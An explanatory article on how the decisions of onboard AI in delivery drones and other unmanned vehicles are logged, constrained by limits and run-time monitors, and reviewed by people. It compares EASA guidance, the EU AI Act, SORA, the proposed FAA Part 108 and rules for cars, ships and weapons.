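# Logging, limiting and reviewing the decisions of onboard AI in drones and other unmanned vehicles

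## What onboard AI does in an unmanned vehicle and how it can be checked

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, car, ship or submarine that travels with no one aboard at the controls. Many now carry onboard AI, which is a trained model that runs on the vehicle's own computer and affects what the vehicle does or reports. A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values called parameters. A training procedure sets these values from example data, so programmers don't write them by hand.

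A perception model turns sensor data into descriptions of the surroundings, such as "person on the landing pad". A routing model proposes a path, a diversion or an order of tasks. An anomaly detector flags abnormal sensor readings or vehicle behaviour. The German Aerospace Center's *ML Applications in Unmanned Aviation Operational Risks and Certification Considerations* names perception as the key application in drones, ahead of trajectory optimisation, motion planning, flight control and anomaly detection.

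All of these models make mistakes, and often nobody is close enough to correct them in time. Developers and operators can record what a model did, limit what its output can cause, or have a person review that output. These checks act at different moments and stop different errors.

### A parcel, a pad and a camera

A drone carrying a parcel reaches a customer's garden, where a mat marked with a large H serves as the landing pad. A camera under the drone films the mat, and a perception model has to classify it as clear or obstructed. If it is clear, the drone descends and leaves the parcel. If a child, a dog or a bicycle is on the mat, the drone should wait, use another spot or return home.

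Companies already fly drones that have to deal with this problem. Amazon says its Prime Air drones use cameras and radar to scan the ground for people, animals and obstacles, and look for a nearby alternative if the spot is not clear. Wing's *Do delivery drones have cameras?* describes a delivery drone that builds a three-dimensional map of points on the ground and moves over slightly when a car is in the way. In the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller lists obstacle detection on delivery pads among the uses of computer vision in aviation. A drone still needs to check the garden on arrival, even if the garden was surveyed beforehand. *An Image Processing Approach for Real-Time Safety Assessment of Autonomous Drone Delivery* points out that a surface generally suitable for deliveries may have a toy or a person on it at the moment of the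 drop.

### From the camera to the motors

*See&Say* (Ghazanfari and Wei, 2026) describes a design for almost exactly this task. The software takes camera frames in batches of five. One model estimates the distance to the surface at every pixel, and a filter marks the places where that distance changes too sharply for flat ground. An object detector separately marks pixels that belong to listed hazards, such as people, cars and bicycles. The software treats a pixel as unsafe if either method marks it. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, then revises the hazard list to fit the scene and returns a yes-or-no flag for the pad.

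When the pad is unsafe, the software lays a grid of circles over the image and gives each circle a score:

safe ratio = 1 − (unsafe pixels in the circle ÷ all pixels in the circle)

Circles that reach a threshold, for instance 0.95, become candidates for the drop, and another model ranks them. At 0.95, a circle of 10,000 pixels can contain 500 unsafe ones and still pass, which may be enough to cover a small object. A person chose the threshold, and that choice affects safety just as the training does.

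Ghazanfari and Wei set the detector's own threshold at 0.5 and mark a pixel as hazardous when its score reaches that value. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms (warnings when nothing is wrong), and customers would miss deliveries because the detector mistook shadows or garden hoses for hazards. A higher threshold would cause more misses (no warning when something is wrong), and a miss can mean that a parcel lands on a child's head. For a given model, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so any claim about a detector's accuracy needs both the false alarm rate and the miss rate.

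The perception model's output goes to the routing model, which proposes the next move: descend, shift two metres to the left, hold or return. On many drones this happens on a second computer. *Companion Computers*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, describes a setup in which a flight controller runs the core flight and safety code while a separate companion computer handles heavier work such as obstacle avoidance. The companion computer sends the flight controller a stream of target positions. In an older edition of PX4's *Obstacle Avoidance* guide, the planner for nearby obstacles sends about 30 messages a second.

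In the PX4 flight controller, an estimator combines sensor readings to compute the drone's position and tilt. A controller compares that state with the target and adjusts the motors to reduce the difference. In an early overview of PX4, Lorenz Meier put the attitude control in this inner loop at more than 250 cycles a second, with a delay under a millisecond.

In this basic chain, no part after the perception model checks the pad again. If the perception model misses the child, the routing model proposes a descent that would be sensible over an empty pad, the flight controller follows it accurately, the motors respond as they should, and the parcel comes down in the wrong place. A driverless car has the same weakness, with steering and brakes in place of the drone's motors.

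The anomaly detector runs alongside this chain. It compares data from the sensors, the estimator and the motors with a pattern of normal flight, and raises a flag if, for example, one motor draws far more current than its commanded thrust should need. The flag can go to the routing model, the flight controller or a remote operator, who supervises the vehicle from elsewhere and can intervene. Wing reports in *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* that onboard software runs constant health and safety checks during every flight, but does not say whether a learned model performs them. A detector that monitors the vehicle's health would not help the child on the mat, because a drone can be working normally as it descends towards a child.

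### Why the models run on the vehicle

A data centre could run a far larger model than a drone can carry, but the drone would have to send its data over a link and wait for an answer. A drone moving at 3 metres a second travels 3 metres during a one-second wait. The link can also fail just when the drone needs it. Amazon lists a cell tower outage among the events that can lead its drones to make a precautionary landing, and a drone that has lost its link still has to find a clear place to land. Bandwidth is also a constraint, because uncompressed full-HD colour video at 30 frames a second amounts to about 1.5 gigabits a second. Compression reduces this enormously, but it loses some detail and adds further delay.

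Ghazanfari and Wei's design shows the other side of the trade-off. Its vision-language model runs through an external service, and they acknowledge that the delay rules out strict real-time use. They suggest running the model periodically, for example every 15 seconds, and consider this sufficient for monitoring a drop. That seems too infrequent to be the only safeguard, because a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 21 metres in that time. A faster system has to monitor the pad between checks, and they propose a quicker detector for such cases.

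An onboard computer drains the battery that keeps the drone in the air, its memory limits the size of the model, and a small airframe has little room for cooling. Developers therefore use smaller models or lower-resolution images, or fly the drone more slowly. The older PX4 guide gives a maximum speed of about 3 metres a second with obstacle avoidance on, and attributes this limit to the computation needed to plan the path. Weight and power also restrict the choice of sensors. Ghazanfari and Wei use a single ordinary camera partly because they judge lidar, which measures distance with laser light, too expensive and power-hungry for light delivery drones.

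Engineers often have to convert a model before it fits the vehicle's hardware. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA distinguishes the trained model from the "inference model", the converted version that runs on the target computer. Testing the trained model on a workstation does not show whether the converted version behaves the same way.

### Why nobody can check a learned model line by line

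Ordinary flight software starts from written requirements. An engineer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, read that code, and test it on both sides of every boundary. PX4's landing planner, for example, checks the ground without using machine learning. It divides the terrain below into a grid, calculates the mean and standard deviation of the measured heights in each cell, and uses them to find flat areas. Anyone can read this rule and work out what it will do and what it leaves out. According to PX4's *Safe Landing (Multicopter + Companion Computer)*, the feature permits landing on roads, and it "forgets" a detected car once it has driven past.

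No comparable rule exists for "there is a child on the mat". Children crouch, wear hats and may be hidden behind a dog, and nobody has written a complete description of how they look from above. Developers use a learned model because they lack such a specification, which a line-by-line check would need. Reading the model's parameters does not supply it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) observes that rules about a network's internal values are opaque and tell an engineer little about the safety of the whole system. EASA describes the change as a shift from programming to learning, and holds that existing assurance methods do not cover the learning process.

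Evidence that the system works must therefore come from the data and the tests, and it depends on the conditions that both represent. The operational domain is the set of stated conditions (place, weather, light, traffic, speed) in which the developer has shown that the system works. EASA adds a narrower term, "operational design domain", for the conditions of the learned component alone. An out-of-distribution input is sensor data unlike the data developers used to train and test the model.

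An input can fall inside one of these boundaries and outside the other. Suppose the operator's stated conditions include winter, but the training images all come from summer. A snow-covered mat is then inside the operational domain but out of distribution, and checking the weather report would not reveal the problem. A model can also fail on an ordinary summer picture that closely resembles its training data, as Dario and colleagues stress, or succeed on an unusual one. They also note that neural networks often give wrong answers with high confidence, so the model's own score is a poor guide to when it needs help.

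More testing reduces the uncertainty but does not eliminate it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, treats monitoring in operation as an extension of testing because no test campaign can cover every situation.

### Log, limit and human review

A log records what the model received, what it put out and what the vehicle then did. It cannot stop the error it records. If the drone drops a parcel on an occupied mat, the log can only help to prevent the next such drop, and only if someone reads it and changes something. According to EASA, recording serves to monitor the system's safety continuously and to support investigations. Both purposes require more than the model's output, because an entry that reads "pad clear" does not establish that the pad was clear. Someone has to check the image afterwards, because the true answer is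 often unavailable while a system operates, as Naveed and colleagues point out.

A limit constrains the model's output before the vehicle acts on it. It may be a ceiling on speed, a geofence (a machine-enforced boundary that the vehicle must stay inside or outside) or a rule that blocks the release of the parcel above a certain height. The most developed form is run-time assurance, in which a monitor can transfer control from the model to a simpler, trusted function. PX4's obstacle-avoidance setup is a small example. It switches the drone to Hold mode if target positions from the companion computer stop for more than half a second. This rule catches a companion computer that has crashed, but not one that sends wrong targets on time.

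Limits work only for harms that someone has specified in advance, and only when the vehicle can measure the condition in the rule. Dario and colleagues make both points about traditional safety monitors. Limits on height and speed meet both conditions. "Never release a parcel within three metres of a person" is just as clear a rule, but the drone needs a perception model to find the person. If that model misses the person, the rule fails along with everything else that relies on the model. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as radar beside the camera, helps to the extent that the two do not fail together.

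Human review is a person's check of a model's output, and its value depends heavily on when it happens.

A reviewer who checks a decision before the vehicle acts on it can prevent an error. An archived operating manual from DroneUp, a drone delivery company, includes such a check. A crew member confirms on the video feed that the delivery area is free of obstructions and announces "clear for delivery" to the rest of the crew. This requires a person for every delivery, and the drone uses battery power hovering while it waits.

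While a drone is acting, a reviewer can only interrupt it. Amazon's operations team monitors the path of every flight, but the drone's navigation system can make the landing decision itself. Suppose a drone takes eight seconds to lower its parcel. The video takes half a second to reach the operator, the stop command takes another half second to return, and the drone needs one second to halt. That leaves the operator six seconds to notice a child on the delivery mat, understand the picture and press the button. If the child runs onto the mat two seconds before the parcel lands, the operator has no time to react.

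Review after the drop depends on the log. It cannot undo what happened, but it can be slow and thorough, and it can correct a model, a threshold or a procedure.

A reviewer needs evidence as well as time. Someone who sees only the words "pad clear" has no grounds to disagree, and needs at least the picture they are based on. EASA asks for explanations with suitable detail and timing, and separates an operator's needs from those of an investigator, who can use far more detail and has days to study it. EASA also bases its levels of AI on how authority is divided between person and machine, and draft guidance from EASA (2026) extends to operations with no person present.

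### What counts as evidence

Claims that these checks work are based on very different kinds of evidence, and one kind cannot replace another. For instance, an experiment may show that a monitor detects blocked pads without showing whether an operator would respond to its warning in time.

| Evidence | What it consists of | What to ask of it |
|---|---|---|
| Design argument | Reasoning from the vehicle's structure that a harm cannot happen or is very unlikely | Which assumptions carry the argument? Does anything check them in flight? |
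| Technical experiment | Engineers run a model or monitor on recorded data, in simulation or in test flights, and count its errors | How far did the test conditions differ from the training data? Are there figures for both false alarms and misses? Did the software run on the vehicle's own computer? |
| Log | The vehicle's record of inputs, outputs and actions | Does it hold what the model received as well as what it put out? Who established what was really there? |
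| Human-operator study | People supervise real or simulated vehicles while researchers introduce faults | Did the participants expect a fault? How many vehicles did each one watch, and how long did they have to respond? |
| Accident investigation | Investigators reconstruct a single event | Which causes did they establish, and which did they infer? One case proves that a failure can happen, but how often does it? |
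| Fleet record | An operator counts incidents over many journeys | How many journeys or hours stand behind the count, and in what conditions? Who decided what to count as an incident? |

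## What regulators ask to be shown

A company that wants to fly parcel drones over European gardens in December 2026 has to meet binding rules on the risk to people on the ground and in other aircraft, but hardly any binding rules cover the AI inside the drones. EASA has described what it expects of a learned model only in guidance and proposals, which developers can use to prepare but are not yet obliged to follow.

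An authority can enforce a binding rule. A proposed rule may still change, and guidance describes an approach that the regulator expects to accept. European aviation also has "acceptable means of compliance". An applicant who follows them satisfies the corresponding rule, while one who uses another method must show that it also meets the rule.

### Who decides, the person or the model

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into levels from 0 to 3 by the relationship between the system and its human user. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (guidance, March 2024) subdivides Levels 1 to 3. The parcel drone could fall under any of them, depending on how its developer divides authority between the AI and the human user.

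| Level | Division of authority | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model gathers or analyses information that no user works with directly and no decision depends on | A model sorts archived garden pictures by season |
| 1A | The model improves what a person perceives, and the person decides and acts | The operator's screen outlines possible hazards on the mat |
| 1B | The model helps a person choose, and the person still decides and acts | The screen recommends waiting, and the operator gives the command |
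| 2A | The model can act automatically towards the person's goal, and the person can override it at any time | The operator picks the drop point, and the model steers the descent |
| 2B | Person and model work on a shared goal, and the person can still override it at any time | The operator and the model settle on a new drop point between them |
| 3A | The model has full authority, and a person monitors from a distance | The drone chooses and descends, and the operator responds to alerts |
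| 3B | The model has full authority, and no person takes part | The drone delivers with nobody watching |

The evidence regulators ask for changes most between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, a person keeps full oversight and remains accountable for the operation. EASA left Level 3 out of Issue 02 and noted that its later guidance would have to address how the transfer of authority affects accountability.

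A company could describe the same drone as Level 2 or Level 3A. Amazon's team monitors every flight, while the drone can make the landing decision itself. The correct level depends on whether someone can really stop a descent at any moment. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, and each makes three deliveries an hour and takes 30 seconds to lower a parcel. If the deliveries fall at random, two or more drones are lowering parcels at the same time for about 9% of the hour. The operator has an override button for each drone but can closely watch only one delivery at a time.

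In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA expects no Level 2 or Level 3A system to be approved before 2035 and expects Level 3B systems to be approved in 2050. He was advising training organisations, and the dates seem to suit airliners better than delivery drones, some of which already choose where to put a parcel down.

### Performance across the operational domain

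The applicant must next justify the model through what EASA calls learning assurance. This is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must perform as required and cope with data it has not seen before. Issue 02 arranges the work as a W, made of two Vs. The first V covers the data, the training and the checks on the trained model. The second covers converting the model for the vehicle's computer and checking it again there.

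EASA's objectives DM-08 and LM-16 concern how fully the data and tests cover the operational design domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that applicants have to show that their data represent the domain and that their verification leaves no gaps in it. One approach EASA suggests is to divide the range of conditions into small boxes, then check how much data each box holds and how steadily the model behaves there.

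The number of boxes grows very quickly. If eight conditions affect the picture of the landing mat (height, sun angle, cloud, rain, ground cover, wear on the mat, tilt and motion blur) and each is divided into five bands, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, boxes. A hundred pictures for each would come to about 39 million, and some boxes describe combinations that hardly ever occur. The developer can merge boxes or leave some out, but must justify each omission or accept a smaller domain in which the drone may fly. *From High-Dimensional Spaces* calls evidence of completeness a significant engineering hurdle.

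Another objective, LM-04, asks for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data already used to measure it. A standard bound from statistics shows what such a claim involves. If a developer tests a finished model on n pictures that played no part in its training, then with probability 1 − δ:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

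With 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, the added margin is about 1.2 percentage points. A model that misjudges 1% of the test pictures therefore has a true error rate of no more than about 2.2%, at 95% confidence. Cutting the margin to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million pictures. The bound assumes that the test pictures are independent of one another and come from the same mix of conditions as the flights. Ten thousand summer pictures would give the same margin, but the result would not cover flights in snow. A generalisation bound is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the test pictures cover the flight conditions.

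EASA limits what a model may do while these methods are immature. Aviation engineers give each item of software or hardware a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At first, EASA will not accept learned components at level A or B. It will accept models trained by unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, only at level D. It also rules out reducing the assurance level for items inside the learned component. EASA sets equivalent limits for air traffic management, using separate scales.

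Under these limits, a perception model trained on labelled pictures could be used at level C. Developers often train anomaly detectors on unlabelled records of normal flight because they have few recorded faults, and such a detector would be limited to level D. A routing model trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, falls outside Issue 02 because EASA left that method for a later edition. To use any of these models where an error could kill someone, a developer has to design the system so that something else prevents the death.

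No finished industry standard specifies the method yet. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, is writing one, numbered ED-324 in Europe. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes it as the first dedicated aviation standard for AI. When *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cited EUROCAE's page in October 2026, the standard was still a draft, with publication planned for 31 December.

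*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also explains why DO-178C, the established standard for aviation software, does not fit learned models. The standard relies on tracing requirements to code, which a learned model does not allow. The paper goes too far when it suggests that neural networks do not give the same output for the same input, since a model with fixed parameters can do so. But even when a model always gives the same answer to a given picture, engineers have no requirement they can use to determine whether its answer to a slightly different picture will be right.

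EASA's current rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, would keep those parameters fixed in flight. According to Halldale, EASA does not currently permit learning during operation in certified environments. Developers train the model offline and introduce each update through a controlled, documented change process. A test report for the parcel drone therefore applies to a particular version of the model, and it can be matched to a flight record only if the record identifies that version.

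### Monitoring in flight

Test evidence holds only while the drone stays within the conditions of the tests, so Issue 02 also has objectives for checking this during operation. Under objective EXP-05, the system should monitor whether its inputs lie within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution. A range check tests one value at a time, so it can miss unusual combinations. For example, the drone may have passed tests in low sun and tests over a wet patio, but the two together can produce a glare that the training data never contained. A check on the distribution of inputs might detect it.

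Under EXP-06, the system should compare its outputs with the performance boundaries that the developer specified. This is difficult because the vehicle usually has no correct answer to check them against. A monitor can detect that the label for the mat flips between "clear" and "obstructed" four times in a second, or that the model has placed a child six metres above the ground. But if the model consistently and plausibly labels an occupied mat as clear, a check on outputs alone will not detect the error.

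Under EXP-04, the system should attach a confidence level to the model's output, and under EXP-07 it should monitor whether that confidence stays within set limits. EASA wants the figure to be based on measurements or a quantified uncertainty, so the network's raw score is not sufficient. A useful confidence figure is calibrated, meaning that when the model calls landing pads clear with 99% confidence, about 99 in 100 of them are clear. To show this, a developer needs pictures with known answers from the conditions in which the drone will fly, so producing evidence for the monitor involves the same data problem as producing evidence for the model.

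EASA wants developers to provide these monitoring functions, but its objectives do not specify how the drone should respond to a warning. It could climb, hold its position or ask a person, but each may be wrong in some circumstances. EASA partly addresses this under a separate heading, safety risk mitigation, which it includes because a developer may never be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet every other objective.

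### Records

EASA's objective EXP-09 most concretely describes what a developer has to provide. The applicant should supply the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain afterwards how the AI behaved and interacted with the user. EASA separates the purposes a record may serve because each needs different contents and equipment.

An operator uses records to monitor its own flights as part of safety management. The developer uses them to check whether the system still behaves as expected in service, for instance whether its inputs have drifted from the conditions assumed in design. For both purposes, EASA expects the records to contain enough information to determine the nature, time and severity of each deviation, and to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs during it and, as far as possible, before it. People entitled to the data should receive it promptly and in full,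 with tools that convert it into a form a person can analyse. They should also be able to gather data over long periods and look for trends.

Accident investigators need more data than routine safety monitoring does, because they have to reconstruct what the system received and produced, and when its cooperation with the operator broke down. EASA notes that this may require recording voices, or even images of what the operator did at the workstation. On an aircraft, the data should be stored in memory that can survive a crash and keep its contents for long periods without power, and investigators should have a way to find it. Routine monitoring does not need a crash-protected recorder.

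Recording should start by the time the AI starts operating and continue at least until it stops. Under EXP-08, the record also includes what the in-flight monitors reported. The AI does not have to make the recording itself, and EASA often prefers a dedicated recorder, which may still capture a fault that freezes the companion computer.

To meet these objectives, the parcel drone's logs would need to include the pictures of the mat, or enough of their content to reconstruct what the model received, along with the model's output, the confidence figure, the warnings and anything the operator did. A file of GPS positions and motor speeds would not be enough. It would show that the drone came down on the child, but not whether the model failed to detect the child, detected the child but its message was lost, or raised a warning that the operator dismissed.

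### A person who can step in, or a substitute for one

EASA's conference paper describes a workable human role as one that covers training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery, so a person with a button is not sufficient evidence of oversight. The paper suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the role they give the person is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For the operator of 20 drones, the answer has to cover the 9% of the hour when two or more of them are lowering parcels.

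EASA's guidance on human factors becomes more detailed as the level rises. For Level 1A, developers can use existing rules for interface design. Level 1B adds principles for explaining an output to the user, and Level 2 adds objectives for working as a team with the system. EASA starts from CS 25.1302, a certification rule for the flight decks of large aeroplanes, where the crew are on board and at risk themselves. A remote operator has a narrower view and a delay on the link, and may have been looking at a different drone a moment earlier, so developers cannot simply reuse evidence from a cockpit.

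On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper (draft guidance), which addresses Level 3. It covers operations in which the person is present remotely or not at all. It also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, in which a program reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. EASA accepted comments until 12 August.

A personal blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises the draft's opening chapters. According to the blog, EASA distinguishes "remote oversight", in which a person intervenes when the system raises an alert, from "delegated oversight", in which an independent technical system monitors in place of a person. EASA reportedly intends both to meet the human oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

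Remote oversight depends on alerts. If the perception model misses the child and no monitor disagrees with it, the operator receives no alert and has no reason to look. Delegated oversight also raises a legal question, because Article 14 refers to oversight by natural persons. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets the article as requiring that a human can override the system, but not that one be present. That interpretation allows for an operator in another city. It is much harder to apply to a drone that nobody can override in time, however good the technical system monitoring it. A developer could reply that people chose that system's rules and can ground the fleet, but this gives them control over later flights, not the current one.

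The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, raises the opposite objection. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-making authority, and warned against rules that could grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. The association is mainly concerned here with crewed aircraft. Applied to parcel drones, its principle would require a person to approve every drop, as DroneUp's procedure did. Most of the economic case for automation depends on avoiding that requirement.

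### EASA's path from guidance to rules

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into regulation under task RMT.0742. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, for supervised and unsupervised learning, and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI to later extensions. The proposal would therefore not cover a drone that chooses where to land when nobody can override it.

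The obligations would continue after a system enters service. EASA told Halldale that organisations would define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records for oversight and investigation. They would also define the operational domain and show that the training, validation and test data represent it. EASA says the framework lets low-risk applications advance faster and reserves the stronger measures for critical uses.

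None of this would change the drone rules by itself. EASA plans a second proposal to connect the general specifications to the regulations for each part of aviation. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the task, lists the regulations EASA intends to amend. Three of them directly concern unmanned aircraft: Regulations 2019/945 on the aircraft, 2019/947 on their operation and 2024/1107 on airworthiness. EASA had planned the second proposal for 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of 10 September 2026, the proposal had not yet appeared. EASA had also not yet published its responses to the comments on the first proposal.

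### How the EU AI Act reaches drones

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its rules for high-risk AI mostly do not apply to a delivery drone's flight functions, at least not directly.

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, and Annex I lists the laws that govern those products. Section A includes toys and medical devices, whose makers must follow the Act's full high-risk rules. Section B includes civil aviation and motor vehicles, and its aviation entry refers specifically to unmanned aircraft and their remote-control equipment. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to Section B products. The Act leaves the law of each sector to introduce the AI requirements for these products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

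Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account when it adopts aviation rules about AI safety components. EASA gives this section as the reason for NPA 2025-07.

Two articles in Section 2 deal directly with logs and human review. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor operation. European standards bodies are drafting a standard for such logs. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people should be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

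Article 19, which commentators often mention together with Article 12, obliges providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Unlike Article 12, it is in Section 3, so Article 108 does not extend it to aviation. The six-month minimum is therefore not a reliable guide to how long drone operators will have to keep flight records. Under EASA's Issue 02, memory should hold data for long periods without power so that the record survives, but no date is set for deleting it.

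The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk rules. According to Mondaq, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as biometrics, law enforcement and border management, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in products under sectoral law. For drones, the duties corresponding to Articles 12 and 14 will begin when the amended aviation regulations take effect, not on the 2028 date, and those regulations do not exist yet.

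The Act can still apply directly to how a drone's images are used. If a police force uses a drone to identify people by their faces, that identification is a listed use regardless of the aircraft, while the drone's navigation software comes under aviation law. The Act does not cover systems built or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Containment under SORA

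Regulation 2019/947 is the binding rule that most affects a parcel drone today. Flights beyond the operator's sight usually need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The usual method is SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, which is an acceptable means of compliance. According to EASA's text of the method, the national authority assesses the safety case and can accept an applicant's assessment in whole or in part, while EASA verifies the aircraft's design.

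The applicant first estimates how dangerous the flight would be if things went wrong. A larger drone over a denser population has a higher ground risk class, and airspace with more traffic has a higher air risk class. Measures such as flying over emptier ground can lower the result. The two classes together give an assurance level from I to VI, which determines how strictly the applicant has to meet each safety objective.

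For each objective, SORA rates how much safety a measure provides and how well the applicant has proved it. At low assurance, the applicant can declare that the measure is in place. At medium assurance, the applicant needs supporting evidence such as analysis or tests, and at high assurance, a competent third party checks the claim. The lower of the two ratings counts, so an excellent geofence supported only by a declaration gets low credit.

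Containment means keeping a failing drone away from people the assessment did not count. The applicant defines an operational volume, in which the drone may fly, and a buffer around it for the ground where a failing drone might come down. Under SORA, the containment required depends on what lies beyond the buffer, so a flight over farmland next to a football stadium needs better containment than the same flight next to more farmland.

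In version 2.0 of the method, the basic requirement is that no probable failure takes the drone outside the operational volume, and the applicant can support this with an appraisal of the design. Where the neighbouring area calls for more, the requirement has several parts:

- The probability of leaving the operational volume must be below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour.
- No single failure may take the drone beyond the buffer.
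- Developers must follow a recognised standard for any software or electronics in which an error could lead directly to such an escape.

Version 2.5, which EASA adopted in 2025, grades containment as low, medium or high.

At a rate of 1 in 10,000 flight hours, a fleet that flies 20,000 hours a year could expect up to two departures from its operational volume each year. An operator would need to fly about 30,000 hours without a departure to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence through flying alone, so applicants rely on design analysis combined with tests of the parts.

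The software requirement is difficult to meet with learned models. If an error in a routing model could take the drone past the buffer, its developer has to follow a recognised development standard, and the dedicated one for machine learning is still a draft. Developers therefore usually assign containment to a separate, simple function that compares the drone's position with the boundary and cuts the motors or forces a landing. Standards such as ASTM F3269 develop this approach further. The applicant then has to prove that the simple function and its position source work, but needs to prove much less about the routing model.

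Containment works because a boundary on a map is easy to define and measure. But a drone can meet every containment requirement while lowering a parcel onto the child on the mat, who is well inside the operational volume. SORA accounts for such people through the ground risk class, as an average density over an area, and sets no comparable boundary around each person.

### The proposed US rule for flights beyond visual line of sight

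On 7 August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). By law, it has 16 months, until 7 December 2026, to issue the final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the final text since 10 July 2026 and was still reviewing it on 3 December. Meanwhile, American companies have flown BVLOS routes under individual waivers, exemptions and certificates.

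Under the proposal, the aircraft would largely fly itself, and a person would give it simple instructions instead of steering by hand. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators would oversee the flights and intervene when necessary. Operators would also have to keep records and report certain safety events to the FAA.

The manufacturer would supply much of the technical evidence and declare that the aircraft meets industry standards accepted by the FAA. Those standards would therefore determine how much evidence is needed about a learned perception model. A manufacturer could meet a standard for flight behaviour by testing the whole aircraft, without producing anything like the evidence of data coverage that EASA describes.

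The proposed right-of-way rules would also change what an onboard model has to detect. In some circumstances, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. Ryan lists exceptions near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas. Where crewed aircraft have to give way, a drone could rely more on radio signals and less on a camera or radar to find aircraft that are not broadcasting. But the pilot of a small aeroplane may not see a small drone in time to give way, whatever the rules require. The FAA reopened comments on these provisions in January 2026, and the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

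### Cars, ships and weapons

Rules for other unmanned vehicles address the same problem with a different emphasis. UN Regulation No. 157, which is binding in the countries that apply it, covers automated lane keeping. It limits the system to roads without pedestrians and cyclists and to a maximum speed, now 130 kilometres an hour. The system must prompt the driver to take over when it reaches the limits of its operating conditions. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, such as slowing to a stop in its lane. A data recorder logs when the system was active and when it prompted the driver to take over. Approval requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety documentation and tests on a track and on public roads.

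The regulation assumes that someone is in the driving seat, so it is a poor model for driverless cars. The UN body responsible for vehicle rules has been preparing a wider regulation on automated driving systems, based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring of vehicles in service.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has been developing a code for autonomous ships, first as a voluntary version and then as a mandatory one planned to enter into force in 2032. The code sets goals, so a shipowner describes the intended operation, defines the conditions in which the ship can operate and shows that it can reach a safe fallback state. Every ship still has a human master, who may be ashore. Because ships often have minutes to respond rather than the seconds a drone has, the safety argument can rely more on remote human review at sea, if the communication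 link holds and the ship detects when it needs human help.

The 2023 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is binding within the department and covers autonomy in weapon systems, including weapons on unmanned vehicles. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but not that a person approve each shot. Senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and developers must verify the software and test the system under realistic conditions. The weapon should complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or seek further instructions. Much of the human judgment comes before launch, when a commander decides where, when and against what to use the weapon.

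### The texts compared

The entries below describe each text as it applies to unmanned vehicles, with its status in December 2026 where a date affects it.

| Text and status | Logs | Limits | Human role | Test evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 (guidance) | Inputs, outputs, monitor results and interactions with the user; crash-resistant memory for investigations | No learned component at assurance level A or B; only level D for unsupervised learning | Person decides at Level 1; full oversight and override at Level 2 | Coverage of the operational design domain, generalisation bounds, checks on the converted model |
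| EASA NPA 2025-07 (proposed) | Traceable records for oversight and investigation | Restricted criticality; no learning during operation | Human oversight for Levels 1 and 2 | Representative data, performance indicators, monitoring in service |
| EASA Proposed Issue 03 (draft guidance) | Builds on Issue 02 | Extends the scope to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning | Person remote or absent at Level 3 | Builds on Issue 02 |
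| EU AI Act (binding, but reaches drone flight functions through future aviation rules) | Automatic event logs under Article 12 | Risk management; the sector's rules supply the detail | People able to understand, override and stop the system under Article 14 | Accuracy, robustness and data quality |
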